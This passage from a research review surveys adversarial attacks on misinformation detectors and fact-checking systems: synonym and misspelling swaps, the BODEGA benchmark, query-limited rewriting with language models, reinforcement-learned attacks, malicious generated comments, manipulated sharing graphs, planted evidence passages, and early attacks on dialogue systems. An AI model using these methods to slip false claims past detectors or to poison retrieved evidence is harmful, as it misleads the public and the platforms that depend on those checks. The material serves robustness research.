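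Fifty stories is a small sample, and the verdicts were unstable. Lai used the same prompt to resubmit the 249 entertainment stories that DeepSeek had wrongly rejected, and DeepSeek changed its verdict on 94 of them. The test also used only true stories, so it provides little evidence on whether a sober rewrite would help a false one pass as true. Still, the test is a reason not to assume that what fools a trained classifier will fool a current language model in the same way.

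### Theories of fragility

Rewriting a whole article can fool a detector because detectors rely on style. It is less obvious why replacing "Despite" with "Given", or a comma with a question mark, should affect them. Researchers have proposed several general explanations for adversarial examples, mostly for images, and the evidence that these apply to text is uneven.

One explanation is the large number of input dimensions, the numbers that represent each input. The share of a ball's volume that lies within 1% of its radius from the surface is 1 − 0.99^*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. This share is about 3% in three dimensions but 95% in 300. If the texts of one class filled a region like this, nearly all of them would be close to its edge, where a small change could move them outside it.

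In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) tested whether models are easier to fool when they represent each word with more numbers, or dimensions. Their models judged whether film reviews and tweets were positive, using between 100 and 1,100 dimensions per word, and each was attacked with a program based on TextFooler. On film reviews, models with more dimensions tended to be slightly easier to fool. Accuracy under attack averaged 29% for the five models with the fewest dimensions and 25% for the five with the most. On tweets the trend was the opposite, with accuracy at 56% for 100 dimensions and 65% for 1,100.

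The researchers found that an attack worked well only on the model it was made for. The other models still had 68% to 86% accuracy on film reviews altered to fool one model. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch in dimensions. But they trained only one model of each size, so the result could equally reflect the generally weak transfer between models described in the previous section. The geometry may also matter less for text, where an attacker has to choose among real words.

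A better-supported explanation is that classifiers learn features that are predictive but fragile. House style predicts the label in Verma's collection, so training rewards a classifier for using it, but the classifier fails when someone changes the style and leaves the claims alone. The most direct evidence comes from the experiments by Wan and colleagues, who planted the feature and watched the models learn it. Fragile features could also explain some single-word attacks. If a classifier relies on many small cues spread through the vocabulary, changing one ordinary word can be enough to change the verdict on a text already close to the threshold. However, nobody in these studies traced a successful one-word swap back to such a cue.

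A third explanation is sparse training data. A classifier sees only a tiny fraction of the ways to phrase a story, and nothing forces it to agree with a human reader on phrasings it hasn't seen. SheepDog supports this explanation, because nearly all of its improvement came from adding rewritten articles to the training set. Collecting more articles of the same kind would probably not have worked. In Verma's collection, 543 articles were enough for an F1 of 0.933, but the collection lacked true and false stories in the same house style. Sparse data and fragile features are therefore closely related, because style predicts the label so well when the examples that would break the link are absent.

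None of these theories explains how a detector's size affects its robustness to attack. Przybyła and colleagues attacked four detectors with between 1 million and 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The smallest detector was the easiest to fool. Of the other three, which were built on pretrained language models, the smallest, BERT, was the hardest to fool on three of the four tasks. The researchers say their results do not explain why accuracy improves with size but robustness does not.

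Verma's audit suggests that a more capable model may learn the shortcut more thoroughly. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, beat the linear classifier on articles similar to its training data, with an F1 of 0.999 against 0.991. On unfamiliar topics, its ability to rank fake articles above real ones fell more than twice as much as the linear classifier's. However, that experiment tested new topics without an attacker. House style also cannot easily explain the widest gap that Przybyła and colleagues found, which was in fact-checking, where the labels do not depend on who published a claim.

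## How often do altered texts get past misinformation detectors in tests?

Published success rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from the length of the texts and the number of queries the attacker may make, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

### Early results

Some of the first figures came from general-purpose attack programs. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler, which replaces the most influential words with synonyms, on classifiers of fake news, topic and sentiment. Przybyła and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the fake-news classifier was significantly more resistant than the others. Attacking it also took thousands of queries per article.

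Koenders, Schneider and colleagues (2021) tested detectors of short false statements in *How Vulnerable Are Automatic Fake News Detection Methods to Adversarial Attacks?* They trained three detectors on fact-checked claims and ran nine ready-made attack programs on about 40 false statements. On average, the programs flipped 65% of the statements that a detector had caught. Leaving out the statements that each detector missed from the start, two of the programs did as follows:

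| Detector | Missed before the attack | Flipped by TextFooler (synonyms) | Flipped by DeepWordBug (misspellings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 15% | 100% | 91% |
| RoBERTa | 2.5% | 95% | 90% |
| Flair | 28% | 92% | 33% |

Koenders and colleagues conclude that Flair is much less vulnerable than the other two models, which are both relatives of BERT. But most of its apparent advantage against synonyms comes from having missed so many statements before they were altered. Its resistance to misspellings looks real. Flair processes each word as a sequence of characters, so a misspelt word probably stays closer to the original than it does in the other models.

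A program that swapped names, numbers and places did badly against all three detectors, at best reversing the verdict on about a fifth of the statements they had caught. This fits the earlier evidence that detectors depend more on wording than on facts.

The sample was so small that each statement accounted for about 2.5 percentage points of the result. The researchers also doubted that the altered statements would convince people. One altered statement reported the death of "Hollywood Action Star Christelle Chan", so it was no longer a rumour about anyone famous.

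### How BODEGA scores an attack

Almost every early study used its own dataset, detector and attack program, so their results weren't comparable. Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA to make comparison possible. They ran eight attack programs against four detectors on each of four tasks (hyperpartisan news, propaganda, fact-checking and rumours), with about 400 texts per task. Six of the programs replace words, DeepWordBug misspells them and SCPN paraphrases whole sentences. Most of the word-replacing programs work greedily, but Genetic keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly copies and combines the most promising ones until one flips the label.

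Each attacked text gets a score between 0 and 1:

score = *C* × *S* × *L*

*C* is 1 if the detector's decision changed and 0 if it did not. *S* is the similarity in meaning between the two texts, estimated by BLEURT, a neural network trained to compare sentences. *L* is the similarity in spelling, calculated as 1 minus the ratio of single-character edits to the length of the longer text.

In the headline about radioactive dust, changing "approaching" to "coming" takes seven edits in 67 characters, so *L* is 1 − 7/67, or about 0.90. If the BLEURT score for similarity in meaning were 0.80 (an invented figure), a successful attack would score 1 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A program's overall score is its average over all the texts, with failures counting as zero.

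SCPN's results show why the score needs all three parts. On hyperpartisan news, it changed 82% of decisions with only about 12 queries per article, but its rewrites were so unlike the originals (scoring 0.09 for similarity in meaning and 0.02 for similarity in spelling) that its overall score rounds to zero.

The table gives the program with the highest success rate on each task, averaged over the four detectors:

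| Task | Program | Decisions changed | Queries per text | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | BERT-ATTACK | 90% | 910 | 0.56 |
| Propaganda | Genetic | 84% | 887 | 0.49 |
| Fact-checking | BERT-ATTACK | 83% | 153 | 0.57 |
| Rumours | BERT-ATTACK | 62% | 860 | 0.25 |

Attacks here succeeded most often on long news articles, which had seemed relatively safe in the TextFooler test. On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK changed 72% of decisions with 76 queries per sentence, while Genetic changed 84% but needed more than ten times as many queries. DeepWordBug kept the texts closest to the originals but changed only 19% to 33% of decisions, depending on the task.

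Przybyła and colleagues suggest that rumours were hardest to attack because each text is a whole Twitter thread, with clues to its credibility in many of the posts. However, these rates come from untargeted attacks, so they include credible threads that the detector rejected after they were altered. In targeted attacks, the best score against BERT rose from 0.20 to 0.39 on rumours and fell from 0.53 to 0.41 on fact-checking, leaving the two tasks almost level.

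The training data may explain this. Non-credible texts make up about a third of the rumour and propaganda data but half of the data for the other two tasks. A detector trained mostly on credible texts probably favours that label, which would make it easier to get a rumour labelled "credible" than to get a credible thread labelled a rumour. Scores on propaganda also rose or stayed the same in the targeted test. For rumours at least, a propagandist could probably achieve a higher success rate than the average.

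For fact-checking, the 83% figure may instead be too high. BODEGA lets an attacker alter any part of the input, including the Wikipedia passages that serve as evidence, so some of the 83% may come from changes to text that the author of a false claim would not normally control.

### Larger detectors

Larger models were not consistently more robust, and this is clearest on fact-checking. The best targeted attack in BODEGA scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52, or 27% higher, against Gemma with 7 billion parameters. The score combines the attack's success with the altered text's similarity to the original, so this doesn't mean that 27 more texts in every hundred got through. Gemma was slightly more accurate than BERT on unaltered texts, with an F-score of 0.97 against 0.94.

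Hyperpartisan news produced the opposite result. The best targeted attack scored only 0.31 against the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, compared with 0.57 to 0.61 against the three smaller detectors. It also needed 2,313 queries per article against Gemma, but 754 against BERT.

It is hard to say how much of either difference comes from size, because the researchers tested only one model of each size. Also, to save computing power, they trained the Gemma models, but not BERT, with a method that adjusts only a small share of the parameters.

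### What more queries can achieve

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a competition in which six teams tried to beat the BODEGA attacks. The organisers added a fifth task, spotting tweets that support false claims about COVID-19, and a detector that the teams learned about only a week before the deadline. The detector was a RoBERTa model hardened by *adversarial training*. The organisers had run BERT-ATTACK on its training texts, then trained it further on the successful attacks and the originals.

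OpenFact and TextTrojaners finished far ahead of the other teams. OpenFact combined several attack programs, trying the next when one failed. Its average score was 0.75, but it did not report its queries. TextTrojaners scored 0.71 with a program called BeamAttack. By comparison, BERT-ATTACK scored 0.43. However, human judges found that most of the two teams' altered fact-checking texts no longer had their original meaning.

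Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), who include members of TextTrojaners, describe BeamAttack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. The program uses *beam search* rather than greedy search, carrying several altered texts forward from each step, so a replacement that looks weak at first can still work in combination with another. RoBERTa, in a separate role as a language model, proposes the replacements, and the program can also delete a word or leave it unchanged. The search usually continues until ten versions have changed the detector's decision, and the program then picks the one closest in meaning to the original.

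This takes many queries. Against the hardened detector on propaganda, the program kept 60 versions at each step and tried 80 replacements for each, which comes to as many as 4,800 queries per step. The table compares its results on that detector with those of BERT-ATTACK:

| Task | BERT-ATTACK: success | BERT-ATTACK: queries | BeamAttack: success | BeamAttack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 67% | 1,782 | 100% | 4,597 |
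| Propaganda | 32% | 118 | 97% | 10,287 |
| Fact-checking | 79% | 164 | 100% | 499 |
| Rumours | 41% | 952 | 87% | 15,458 |
| COVID-19 claims | 68% | 198 | 100% | 6,491 |

Fazla and colleagues report a success rate of over 99% for BeamAttack in their abstract, but their full results average 97% over the five tasks and three detectors. The lowest success rate is 80%, for rumours on the ordinary BERT detector.

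Hardening seems to have helped against BERT-ATTACK, the program that supplied the training examples, at least on some tasks. On propaganda, BERT-ATTACK's success rate was 70% against the ordinary BERT detector and 32% against the hardened RoBERTa. On hyperpartisan news, the rates were 96% and 67%. Fact-checking showed no improvement. Since the two detectors are different models, the hardening may not account for the whole gap. Any protection it gave failed against a wider search.

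BeamAttack used most of its queries to improve attacks that had already worked. In a trial on 30 propaganda sentences, Fazla and colleagues varied the number of texts that the program carried forward. With ten, it fooled the hardened detector on 93% of the sentences, using 531 queries per sentence. With 100, it succeeded every time but used 16,500 queries, and the average score rose only from 0.44 to 0.55. An attacker who cares little about the quality of the altered text could therefore use far fewer queries than the table suggests.

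Some competitors needed even fewer queries. The team TurQUaz inserted spaces into words and replaced characters with lookalikes. With about 91 queries per text, it fooled the hardened detector on every fact-checking text. The same approach worked on only 26% of the propaganda sentences.

Across its 6,503 successful attacks, BeamAttack inserted "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, apparently because these words strongly affected the detectors' scores. More than a third of the successful texts differed from the original by a single replacement. These results are consistent with the detectors having learned to treat certain words as signs of credibility or its absence.

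### An attacker with fifty tries

A social network would probably notice someone submitting thousands of versions of the same article. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) cite estimates that social media sites let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. BeamAttack averaged 4,328 queries per news article against the ordinary BERT detector, which would take more than six weeks at 100 posts a day, and the news would be old by then. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, they allowed 50 queries per text and designed a program, TREPAT, to work well within that limit.

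TREPAT first cuts the text into sentences or phrases and asks a language model to rephrase each one. In one of their examples, the original is "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent", and the model returns "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". The program compares the two word by word and extracts three separate edits:

- "rise of" becomes "surge in"
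- "is resulting in" becomes "has caused"
- "discontent" becomes "unease"

It then applies the edits one at a time and submits each version to the detector. Beam search keeps the five versions that lower the score most and adds further edits to them. Three edits allow only seven altered versions of the sentence, so 50 queries are more than enough to test them all. The language model has already proposed plausible wording, so the detector's scores are needed only to choose among a short list. An edit can also span several words, whereas BERT-ATTACK replaces words one at a time.

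A simpler variant skips the splitting and submits the rephrased passages as they are. The table gives success rates against the BERT detector, with BERT-ATTACK's unlimited results from the 2024 competition for comparison:

| Program | Query limit | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | none | 96% | 70% | 77% | 44% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 50 | 0% | 35% | 31% | 5% |
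| BeamAttack (reduced settings) | 50 | 0% | 24% | 10% | 4% |
| TREPAT, full | 50 | 19% | 39% | 44% | 14% |
| TREPAT, simple | 50 | 30% | 56% | 64% | 17% |

BERT-ATTACK fails completely on news articles when it is limited to 50 queries. The articles average 709 words, and ranking the words uses up all the queries before the attack has replaced any. When the researchers had it choose words at random instead, it succeeded on 11% of the articles. Propaganda sentences average 24 words, so ranking the words leaves about half the queries for replacements, and the limit only halved the success rate.

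Testing with only one attack can therefore make a query limit look much stronger than it is. With a limit of 50 queries, BERT-ATTACK got no news articles past the BERT detector, but the simple version of TREPAT got 30% past it. The limit still helps, since BERT-ATTACK got 96% past the detector without one. Averaged over tasks and detectors, TREPAT did best with budgets of 10 to 100 queries, and BeamAttack performed strongly only at 250.

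The simple version's higher success rates come partly from changing more of the text. On propaganda, its rewrites scored 0.54 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.71 for the full version, and its overall score was lower (0.16 against 0.23). On news articles, the difference in similarity was small (0.90 against 0.94) because rewriting a few sentences leaves most of a long article unchanged.

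In preliminary tests, the most effective instruction to the language model was to rewrite the text in a style unlike its own. Informal rewrites worked best on news and encyclopaedia text, and formal ones on tweets. The gains were modest but consistent with detectors relying on style. The attacker doesn't need a powerful language model. The smallest of the six tested, with 1 billion parameters, got the best results on news and rumours.

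TREPAT still has one unrealistic advantage, access to the detector's confidence score. Przybyła and colleagues deliberately kept this feature so that companies could test their own filters with TREPAT but outsiders could not easily use it against them. An attacker who saw only "accepted" or "rejected" could not tell which five versions to keep.

### Practising on the victim first

All of these programs start from scratch with each text, whereas a professional propaganda operation would remember what had worked before. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, simulated this kind of learning with XARELLO, a program that is trained against a detector before attacking it.

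XARELLO uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Each action replaces one token with one of 20 candidates. If the detector's decision changes, the reward is 1. Otherwise, the reward is the amount by which the score moved toward a different decision. For example, replacing a word in the radioactive-dust headline and lowering its score from 0.83 to 0.71 would give a reward of 0.12. From many such trials, a neural network learns to predict which replacements will work in which contexts, including in new texts.

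After practice, the XARELLO attack fooled the BERT detector on 99.5% of fact-checking texts, with an average of 7.4 queries. Without practice, it succeeded on 86% with 74 queries, while BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 77% with 147. Practice therefore accounts for about half of the reduction in queries between BERT-ATTACK and the practised version of XARELLO. On propaganda, the practised version succeeded on 96% of sentences with 30 queries each.

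Those averages leave out the queries XARELLO used during practice. For fact-checking, it went through 3,200 texts 20 times, making 5 to 25 replacements per text each time. If each replacement took one query, practice used between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries. XARELLO saves about 140 queries per text compared with BERT-ATTACK, so it would have to attack at least 2,300 texts to save as many queries as it used during practice. The platform would also have to leave its detector unchanged throughout, and Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's practicality depends on how often platforms update their models.

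Practice helped much less with long texts. XARELLO's success rate against BERT was 44% on rumours and 58% on hyperpartisan news, where BERT-ATTACK's was 96%. A news article often fills the detector's 512-token limit. With 20 candidates for each token, the program has more than 10,000 possible first replacements, and during practice it could make only five replacements before starting again.

### Asking a language model directly

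The detectors in these tests were all trained on labelled examples. Someone could now instead ask a general-purpose language model whether a claim is true. The restyling experiments described earlier showed that changing a text's tone can make such models less accurate. In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) tried a different method, hiding a false claim inside another task.

Researchers collected false headlines from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and used GPT-4o-mini to recast 5,000 of them in three ways. Some became multiple-choice "Why" questions, which take the claim for granted and invite an answer about its cause. An invented example is "Why is radioactive dust approaching Poland?" Others became short passages in French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese for the model being tested to translate into English, and the rest became long articles for it to summarise.

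Aldahoul and Zaki tested Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on tasks that contained false claims. It answered 97.7% of the quiz questions without objecting to the false claim, and it never objected when asked to translate from French or to summarise. They count each of these cases as a successful attack, but the model had not been asked to check the claims, and a human translator would also translate an article's errors. The results show that the model rarely warns about false claims unprompted, which matters if people use it to translate or summarise news. They don't measure how often rewording a text reverses a detector's verdict.

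When Aldahoul and Zaki asked Llama directly whether headlines contained misinformation, it missed 47% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 31% of the true ones. Many false headlines would therefore get past the model without being altered.

They then connected Llama to a database of false headlines. The system finds the stored headline most similar to the text, and Llama checks whether the two match. The system caught 97% of the false claims in quizzes, 99% of those in summarisation tasks and 95% to 98% of those in translation tasks, depending on the language. It correctly passed 87% to 95% of the true material.

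These rates apply only to falsehoods that fact-checkers have already recorded, because the researchers made the test texts from headlines in the database. A new false claim would have no match. The researchers also told Llama to decide whether a text discussed the same topic as a stored headline, so the system might well flag an article that debunks the claim. The test would not have revealed this problem because its true material came from unrelated true headlines.

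Research on how language models fail as detectors lags behind their use. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a survey of work up to June 2026, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) found far more research on language models as tools for attackers or defenders than on their weaknesses as part of a detection system, although research on those weaknesses has recently grown. The attack tests above also used models that are old by current standards, since even Gemma and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. Lai's experiment tested newer models, but it used only true stories, and no attacker searched for wording that would change the verdict.

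## Can a detector be misled through comments, sharing patterns or evidence?

The attacks described so far work only if the attacker can change the text that the detector judges. Many detectors also use readers' comments, the record of who shared a story, or documents from a search, and outsiders can often add to all three. These additions don't change the article, so its correct label stays the same whatever the attacker writes, and the attacker doesn't have to preserve meaning as in a rewording attack. Attackers can also alter images. In *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2022) altered both the words and the images of posts, and the accuracy of five detectors fell from above 70% to about 40%.

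### Comments that change the verdict

Le, Wang and Lee (2020), in *MALCOM*, trained a program to write comments that push a detector towards a chosen label. It writes one word at a time, starting from the article and some random numbers, so it can write many different comments on the same article. It first learns to imitate real comments. Further training then adjusts it in three ways. A second network learns to tell its comments from human ones, which pushes the program to write more naturally. A penalty keeps the comments close in topic to the articles' headlines. Finally, a fake-news detector scores each article with the new comment attached, and the detector's gradients show how to change the comment to move the verdict towards the chosen label.

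Le and colleagues tested the program on celebrity stories from GossipCop and Twitter rumours from the PHEME collection. In the white-box setting, the comments produced the label "real" 98% of the time on the celebrity stories and 97% of the time on the rumours. They then used the same detector as a surrogate and tried the comments on five others without querying them first. The attack succeeded 88% to 96% of the time on celebrity stories and 76% to 89% of the time on rumours.

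Reworded texts rarely transfer this well, probably in part because a comment can contain whatever words push a detector hardest towards a label, while a reworded article must stay close to the original. Le and colleagues also trained all the detectors on the same data as the surrogate. A real attacker would have only part of that advantage.

These rates apply to newly published articles with no other comments, so the malicious comment was the only one the detector could use. A version of the program trained without the detector's gradients, and therefore not trained to favour either label, still scored 43% on GossipCop, which makes 43% a better baseline than zero for judging the 98%. On articles that already had up to 20 comments, the white-box attack worked at least 80% of the time if the attacker added two comments for every five already there.

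An attacker may not need the program, because copying a real comment from a related article with the desired label worked 64% to 82% of the time against the five detectors. Wei and colleagues mention a later attack that also uses only real users' comments.

The same method can make true stories look fake. In the white-box setting, this succeeded about 92% of the time on GossipCop and 95% on PHEME. In one example, a detector correctly classified an article that *The Guardian* posted in June 2018 as real, but switched to fake after the program added the comment "he's a conservative from a few months ago", which has no bearing on the article's accuracy. Moderators would struggle to spot such comments themselves, since crowd workers recognised machine-written ones only 61% of the time.

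### Training on malicious comments

Tong, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Adaptive Adversarial Learning for Robust Fake News Detection Against Malicious Comments*, tested whether a detector can learn to resist such comments. They had language models write three types of comment, which distort facts, use faulty reasoning or appeal to emotion. In one example, the comments respond to a true report that a local health bureau had recorded no new cases of respiratory illness. The first invents 47 hidden cases, the second argues that the advice to wear masks proves the figures false, and the third claims that a friend at the hospital knows of concealed deaths.

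The table gives F1 scores for GenFEND, an existing detector that adds machine-written comments to readers' comments, and for CogniDir, which Tong and colleagues built. Weibo16 and Weibo20 contain Chinese social media posts, and RumourEval-19 is in English.

| Dataset | Detector | Original comments | Malicious comments | Malicious comments, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | GenFEND | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
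| Weibo16 | CogniDir | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Weibo20 | GenFEND | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Weibo20 | CogniDir | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| RumourEval-19 | GenFEND | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| RumourEval-19 | CogniDir | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

Malicious comments caused GenFEND to accept 32% to 50% of the fake stories it had previously caught and reject 36% to 55% of the real ones it had previously accepted, depending on the dataset. Training on malicious comments restored almost all the performance CogniDir had lost, and between about half and five-sixths of what GenFEND had lost.

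The "group-adaptive" part of the method decides how much of each type of comment to include in training. After each round, the researchers give every type a vulnerability score *s*, which is roughly higher where the detector is less accurate and less sure of the right answer. Type *j* then makes up this share of the malicious comments in the next round:

share of *j* = (*s*ⱼ + 1) / Σ(*s*ₖ + 1)

Hypothetical scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 would give shares of 30%, 33% and 37%. The adjustment is small, and no type's share ever falls to zero.

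The recovery may be smaller than it looks. In an earlier version of the experiment, a single language model wrote the malicious comments for both training and testing. The trained detector then scored 0.92 on RumourEval-19 under attack, above the 0.82 it had reached with no attack. Tong and colleagues suspected that it had partly learned to recognise that model's writing. With a mixture of three models, the score fell to 0.81. But the same mixture apparently supplied both the training and the test comments, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would handle comments from an unfamiliar source.

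The first published design also used a heavy attack, in which at least three of the six comments on each test story were malicious. The test sets were small, and the one from RumourEval-19 had only 16 fake stories.

Language models that the researchers prompted without further training were easier to mislead. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.83 on Weibo16 with the original comments and 0.28 with malicious ones. When the researchers removed the randomness from its answers, it scored 0.50 under attack, so the drop depends partly on how the operator sets up the model.

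### Accounts that share the right stories

Some detectors combine the text of a story with a record of who shared it. They treat the platform as a graph that links each user to the posts they have shared. A *graph neural network* then represents each post by combining its features with those of the accounts that shared it, which in turn reflect the other posts those accounts have shared. A false story can therefore look more credible if the people who share it otherwise share true news.

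In *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) simulated an attacker who controls some accounts but cannot edit or delete anything. In their main test, accounts that had already shared the target story then shared other posts. This manipulation is harder to notice because it adds no new activity to the story itself.

For stories from PolitiFact, the attacker had 100 bots, 50 partly automated accounts and 20 paid crowd workers. Each bot could add one share, each partly automated account three and each crowd worker five, for a total of at most 350 new shares in a graph that already had more than a million. The attack program was trained by reinforcement learning to choose which account should share which post, with a reward of 1 if the detector mislabelled the target and −1 if it did not.

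The table shows how often three types of network labelled fake PolitiFact stories as real after the attack, along with each network's usual error rate on true and fake stories together:

| Network | Usual error rate | After random sharing | After learned sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 13% | 45% | 92% |
| GAT | 14% | 14% | 33% |
| GraphSAGE | 20% | 13% | 28% |

On GossipCop, Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 64% of fake stories against GCN, 36% against GraphSAGE and 21% against GAT. They count every mislabelled target as a success, so some of the lower figures may include errors that the network would have made anyway. This doubt doesn't apply to the attack on GCN. GCN takes a weighted average over a post's neighbours, so a few unusual neighbours can shift the result a long way. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, which may explain why the attack succeeded less often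 against it.

Widely shared stories were much harder to disguise. In a test with ten crowd workers, the attack succeeded against GCN on 30% of PolitiFact stories with fewer than 10 shares and 6% of those with at least 100. As with comments, attacks work best early, before many real users have reacted, which is also when catching a false story could do the most good.

The simulated attacker had considerable advantages because it could see the whole graph, knew which type of network the detector used and could test its moves freely on a model of that type. Accounts with a long record of sharing true news are also expensive to build up or hire, while posting a comment requires only a new account.

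### Where evidence enters

Fact-checking systems retrieve evidence on a claim and compare the two. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) also includes in the fact-checking process picking out the claims worth checking beforehand and writing a justification for the verdict afterwards.

Of the 53 attacks in this survey, 38 manipulate the claim and 13 manipulate the evidence. The other two create new pairs of claims and evidence that expose biases in the training data. Published defences addressed only 13 of the 53 attacks.

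Changing a claim can disrupt the search for evidence as well as the verdict. When researchers rewrote claims in a chatty style, one search tool found 72% of the relevant documents, down from 90%. A fact-checking system may then fail even if the step that gives the verdict would have handled the informal wording correctly.

An attacker who targets the evidence can add false documents or make true ones harder to find. Wei and colleagues describe planted documents that interfere with the use of correct evidence, and text containing instructions to the language model that acts as judge. Hiding evidence and planting it tend to cause different errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence (2026)* cites earlier work in which incomplete evidence mostly led to the verdict "not enough evidence". This error is milder than endorsing a falsehood, but it may still leave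 a false claim without a warning label.

### How much a few planted passages can do

In *Fact2Fiction*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of planted evidence on two systems, DEFAME and InFact. Both use language models to break a claim into smaller questions and research each one. Each claim came with an average of about 823 passages collected through Google Search. The researchers added 1% as many false passages, or about eight per claim, and tested only claims the system had previously judged correctly.

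The planted false passages reversed the verdict on 42% of claims for DEFAME and 46% for InFact, turning "supported" into "refuted" or the other way round. In total, DEFAME gave wrong verdicts on 56% of claims and InFact on 65%, including wrong verdicts of "not enough evidence". The false passages made up only a quarter of what InFact retrieved.

Splitting a claim into questions did give some protection against an older attack, whose passages targeted the claim as a whole. That attack reversed 42% of verdicts in a simple system that searched for the entire claim, compared with 34% in DEFAME and 36% in InFact. To illustrate why, He and colleagues use a claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple advertisement. Asking where the story first appeared leads to a satirical website, and passages about the letter don't hide that source.

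The new attack was more successful partly because it also used the smaller questions and the justifications that the systems publish. Using the justifications to decide where to concentrate the false passages raised the reversal rate by up to 12 percentage points. Designers therefore face a conflict, because readers need the same justifications to judge whether to trust a verdict.

The researchers put their passages directly into the collection that each system searched. On the open web, an attacker would have to publish them somewhere that the search engine indexes and ranks highly enough, so getting eight passages to succeed could take many more attempts. The main results also come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

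A later paper, *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026), also found that a small amount of false material could have a disproportionate effect. Fluent false passages made up 3.1% to 7.4% of the collection but up to 35.2% of the top search results, and F1 fell by up to 46.9%. A new filter that looks for passages similar in meaning but distinct in vocabulary detected 70% to 86% of the false passages. On one dataset, it recovered 73% to 80% of the lost performance.

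### Does checking evidence remove the weakness?

Checking evidence largely solves the problem of style, because rewriting the radioactive-dust headline in a sober tone doesn't change what reliable sources have reported about Ukrainian power plants. But the verdict then depends on the pages the search finds, and an attacker can write some of those pages. Doing so usually takes more work than changing a word, though the attacker doesn't need any control over the post that makes the claim.

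Some systems also use their evidence less than they appear to. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes language models whose verdicts stayed the same after the researchers removed the supporting evidence, partly because the models relied on what they had learned in training. This over-stability might protect a system from planted passages about a well-known claim, but it would make the system slow to respond to a genuine correction.

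The model's training data contains nothing relevant to a new event, such as a fire reported this morning, so the model has to rely on search results. Few reliable reports exist at first, and a handful of false ones could easily outnumber them. Restricting the search to established publishers would keep out most planted pages, but the system would then often have to answer "not enough evidence" until those publishers covered the story.

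## What did the first attacks on dialogue systems show?

An attack on a detector aims only to change a label, but between 2018 and 2022 researchers attacked dialogue systems with four aims: to disturb the reply, to obtain a reply chosen in advance, to provoke an offensive reply, and to win a negotiation. The systems they attacked were small neural networks, far weaker than current chatbots, so the success rates are a poor guide to today's systems. The experiments are still useful for their methods and for showing how hard it was to define success.

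### Small edits to a support question

Niu and Bansal, who distinguished over-sensitivity from over-stability, tested chatbots for both. The chatbots were trained on the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, which contains a million two-person conversations about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system.

Five of the researchers' edits should not change the chatbot's reply: swapping neighbouring words, dropping common words such as "the", replacing words using a paraphrase dictionary, paraphrasing whole sentences with a neural network, and inserting grammar mistakes. Adding "not" to the verb or replacing a word with its opposite should change the reply. The researchers made every edit without looking at the chatbot's output, so the test resembles careless typing more than an attacker's search.

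They scored each reply by comparing its technical verbs, such as "install" and "download", with those in the reply that a human helper had given in the original conversation. The table shows the resulting F1 scores, out of 100, for a chatbot called VHRED:

| Edit to the conversation | Before retraining | After retraining on that edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | – |
| Swapped words | 6.10 | 6.47 |
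| Dropped words | 5.49 | 6.23 |
| Dictionary paraphrase | 5.38 | 6.39 |
| Neural paraphrase | 4.25 | 5.89 |
| Grammar mistakes | 5.60 | 5.93 |
| Added "not" | 6.06 | 5.01 |
| Opposite word | 5.85 | 5.43 |

Even with no edits, VHRED scored only 5.94, so it rarely named the action that the human helper had named. Neural paraphrasing lowered the score the most, by 28%, but some of that drop was probably due to flaws in the paraphrases. For example, the paraphrasing network turned "download latest compat-wireless and compile" into "download latest and compile", which leaves out the name of the software. Human judges gave its paraphrases an average of 3.26 out of 5.

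In the last two rows, a good chatbot's score should fall because the original reply no longer fits, but VHRED's score barely moved. Niu and Bansal also measured how similar its replies were before and after each edit, with 1 as the maximum. The similarity was 0.69 after a "not" was added and 0.71 after words were swapped, so VHRED changed its replies about as much for a reversal of meaning as for a harmless slip. In one case, VHRED gave the same reply to advice to reinstall a program called grub and to advice not to reinstall it.

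To correct over-sensitivity, the researchers continued training on the edited conversations, paired with the original human replies. Over-stability needed the opposite lesson, so they added a penalty:

max(0, 0.1 + log *P*(*g* | *a*) − log *P*(*g* | *s*))

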